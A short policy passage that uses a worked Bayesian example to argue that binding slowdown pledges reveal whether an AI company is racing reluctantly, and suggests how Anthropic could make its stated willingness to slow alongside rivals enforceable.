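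A company's willingness to bind itself would help to show whether it is racing reluctantly. Suppose an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to be a reluctant racer or an accelerationist. Suppose also that nine in ten reluctant companies would praise slowing down in a speech, but so would seven in ten accelerationist ones, because it is good publicity. After the speech, the outsider should think the company is 56% likely to be reluctant. Now suppose the company can sign a binding promise to slow down if all its rivals verifiably do. Suppose nine in ten reluctant companies would sign, but only two in ten accelerationist ones, because their rivals might agree and they would then have to slow down. A signature would raise the probability that the company is reluctant from 50% to 82%, and a refusal would lower it to 11%.

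An equal slowdown would keep the leading company in front, so agreeing to one would reveal less about its intentions than accepting a fixed ceiling on capability would.

Anthropic has said it expects to slow down alongside its rivals. To make that an enforceable promise, it would have to specify which rivals count, the threshold at which it would stop, and who would decide whether everyone had complied. Its lawyers might object that making such an offer to competitors invites another antitrust suit. Anthropic could instead put the same terms in a draft bill, since American companies can legally lobby together for a law that restrains them all.
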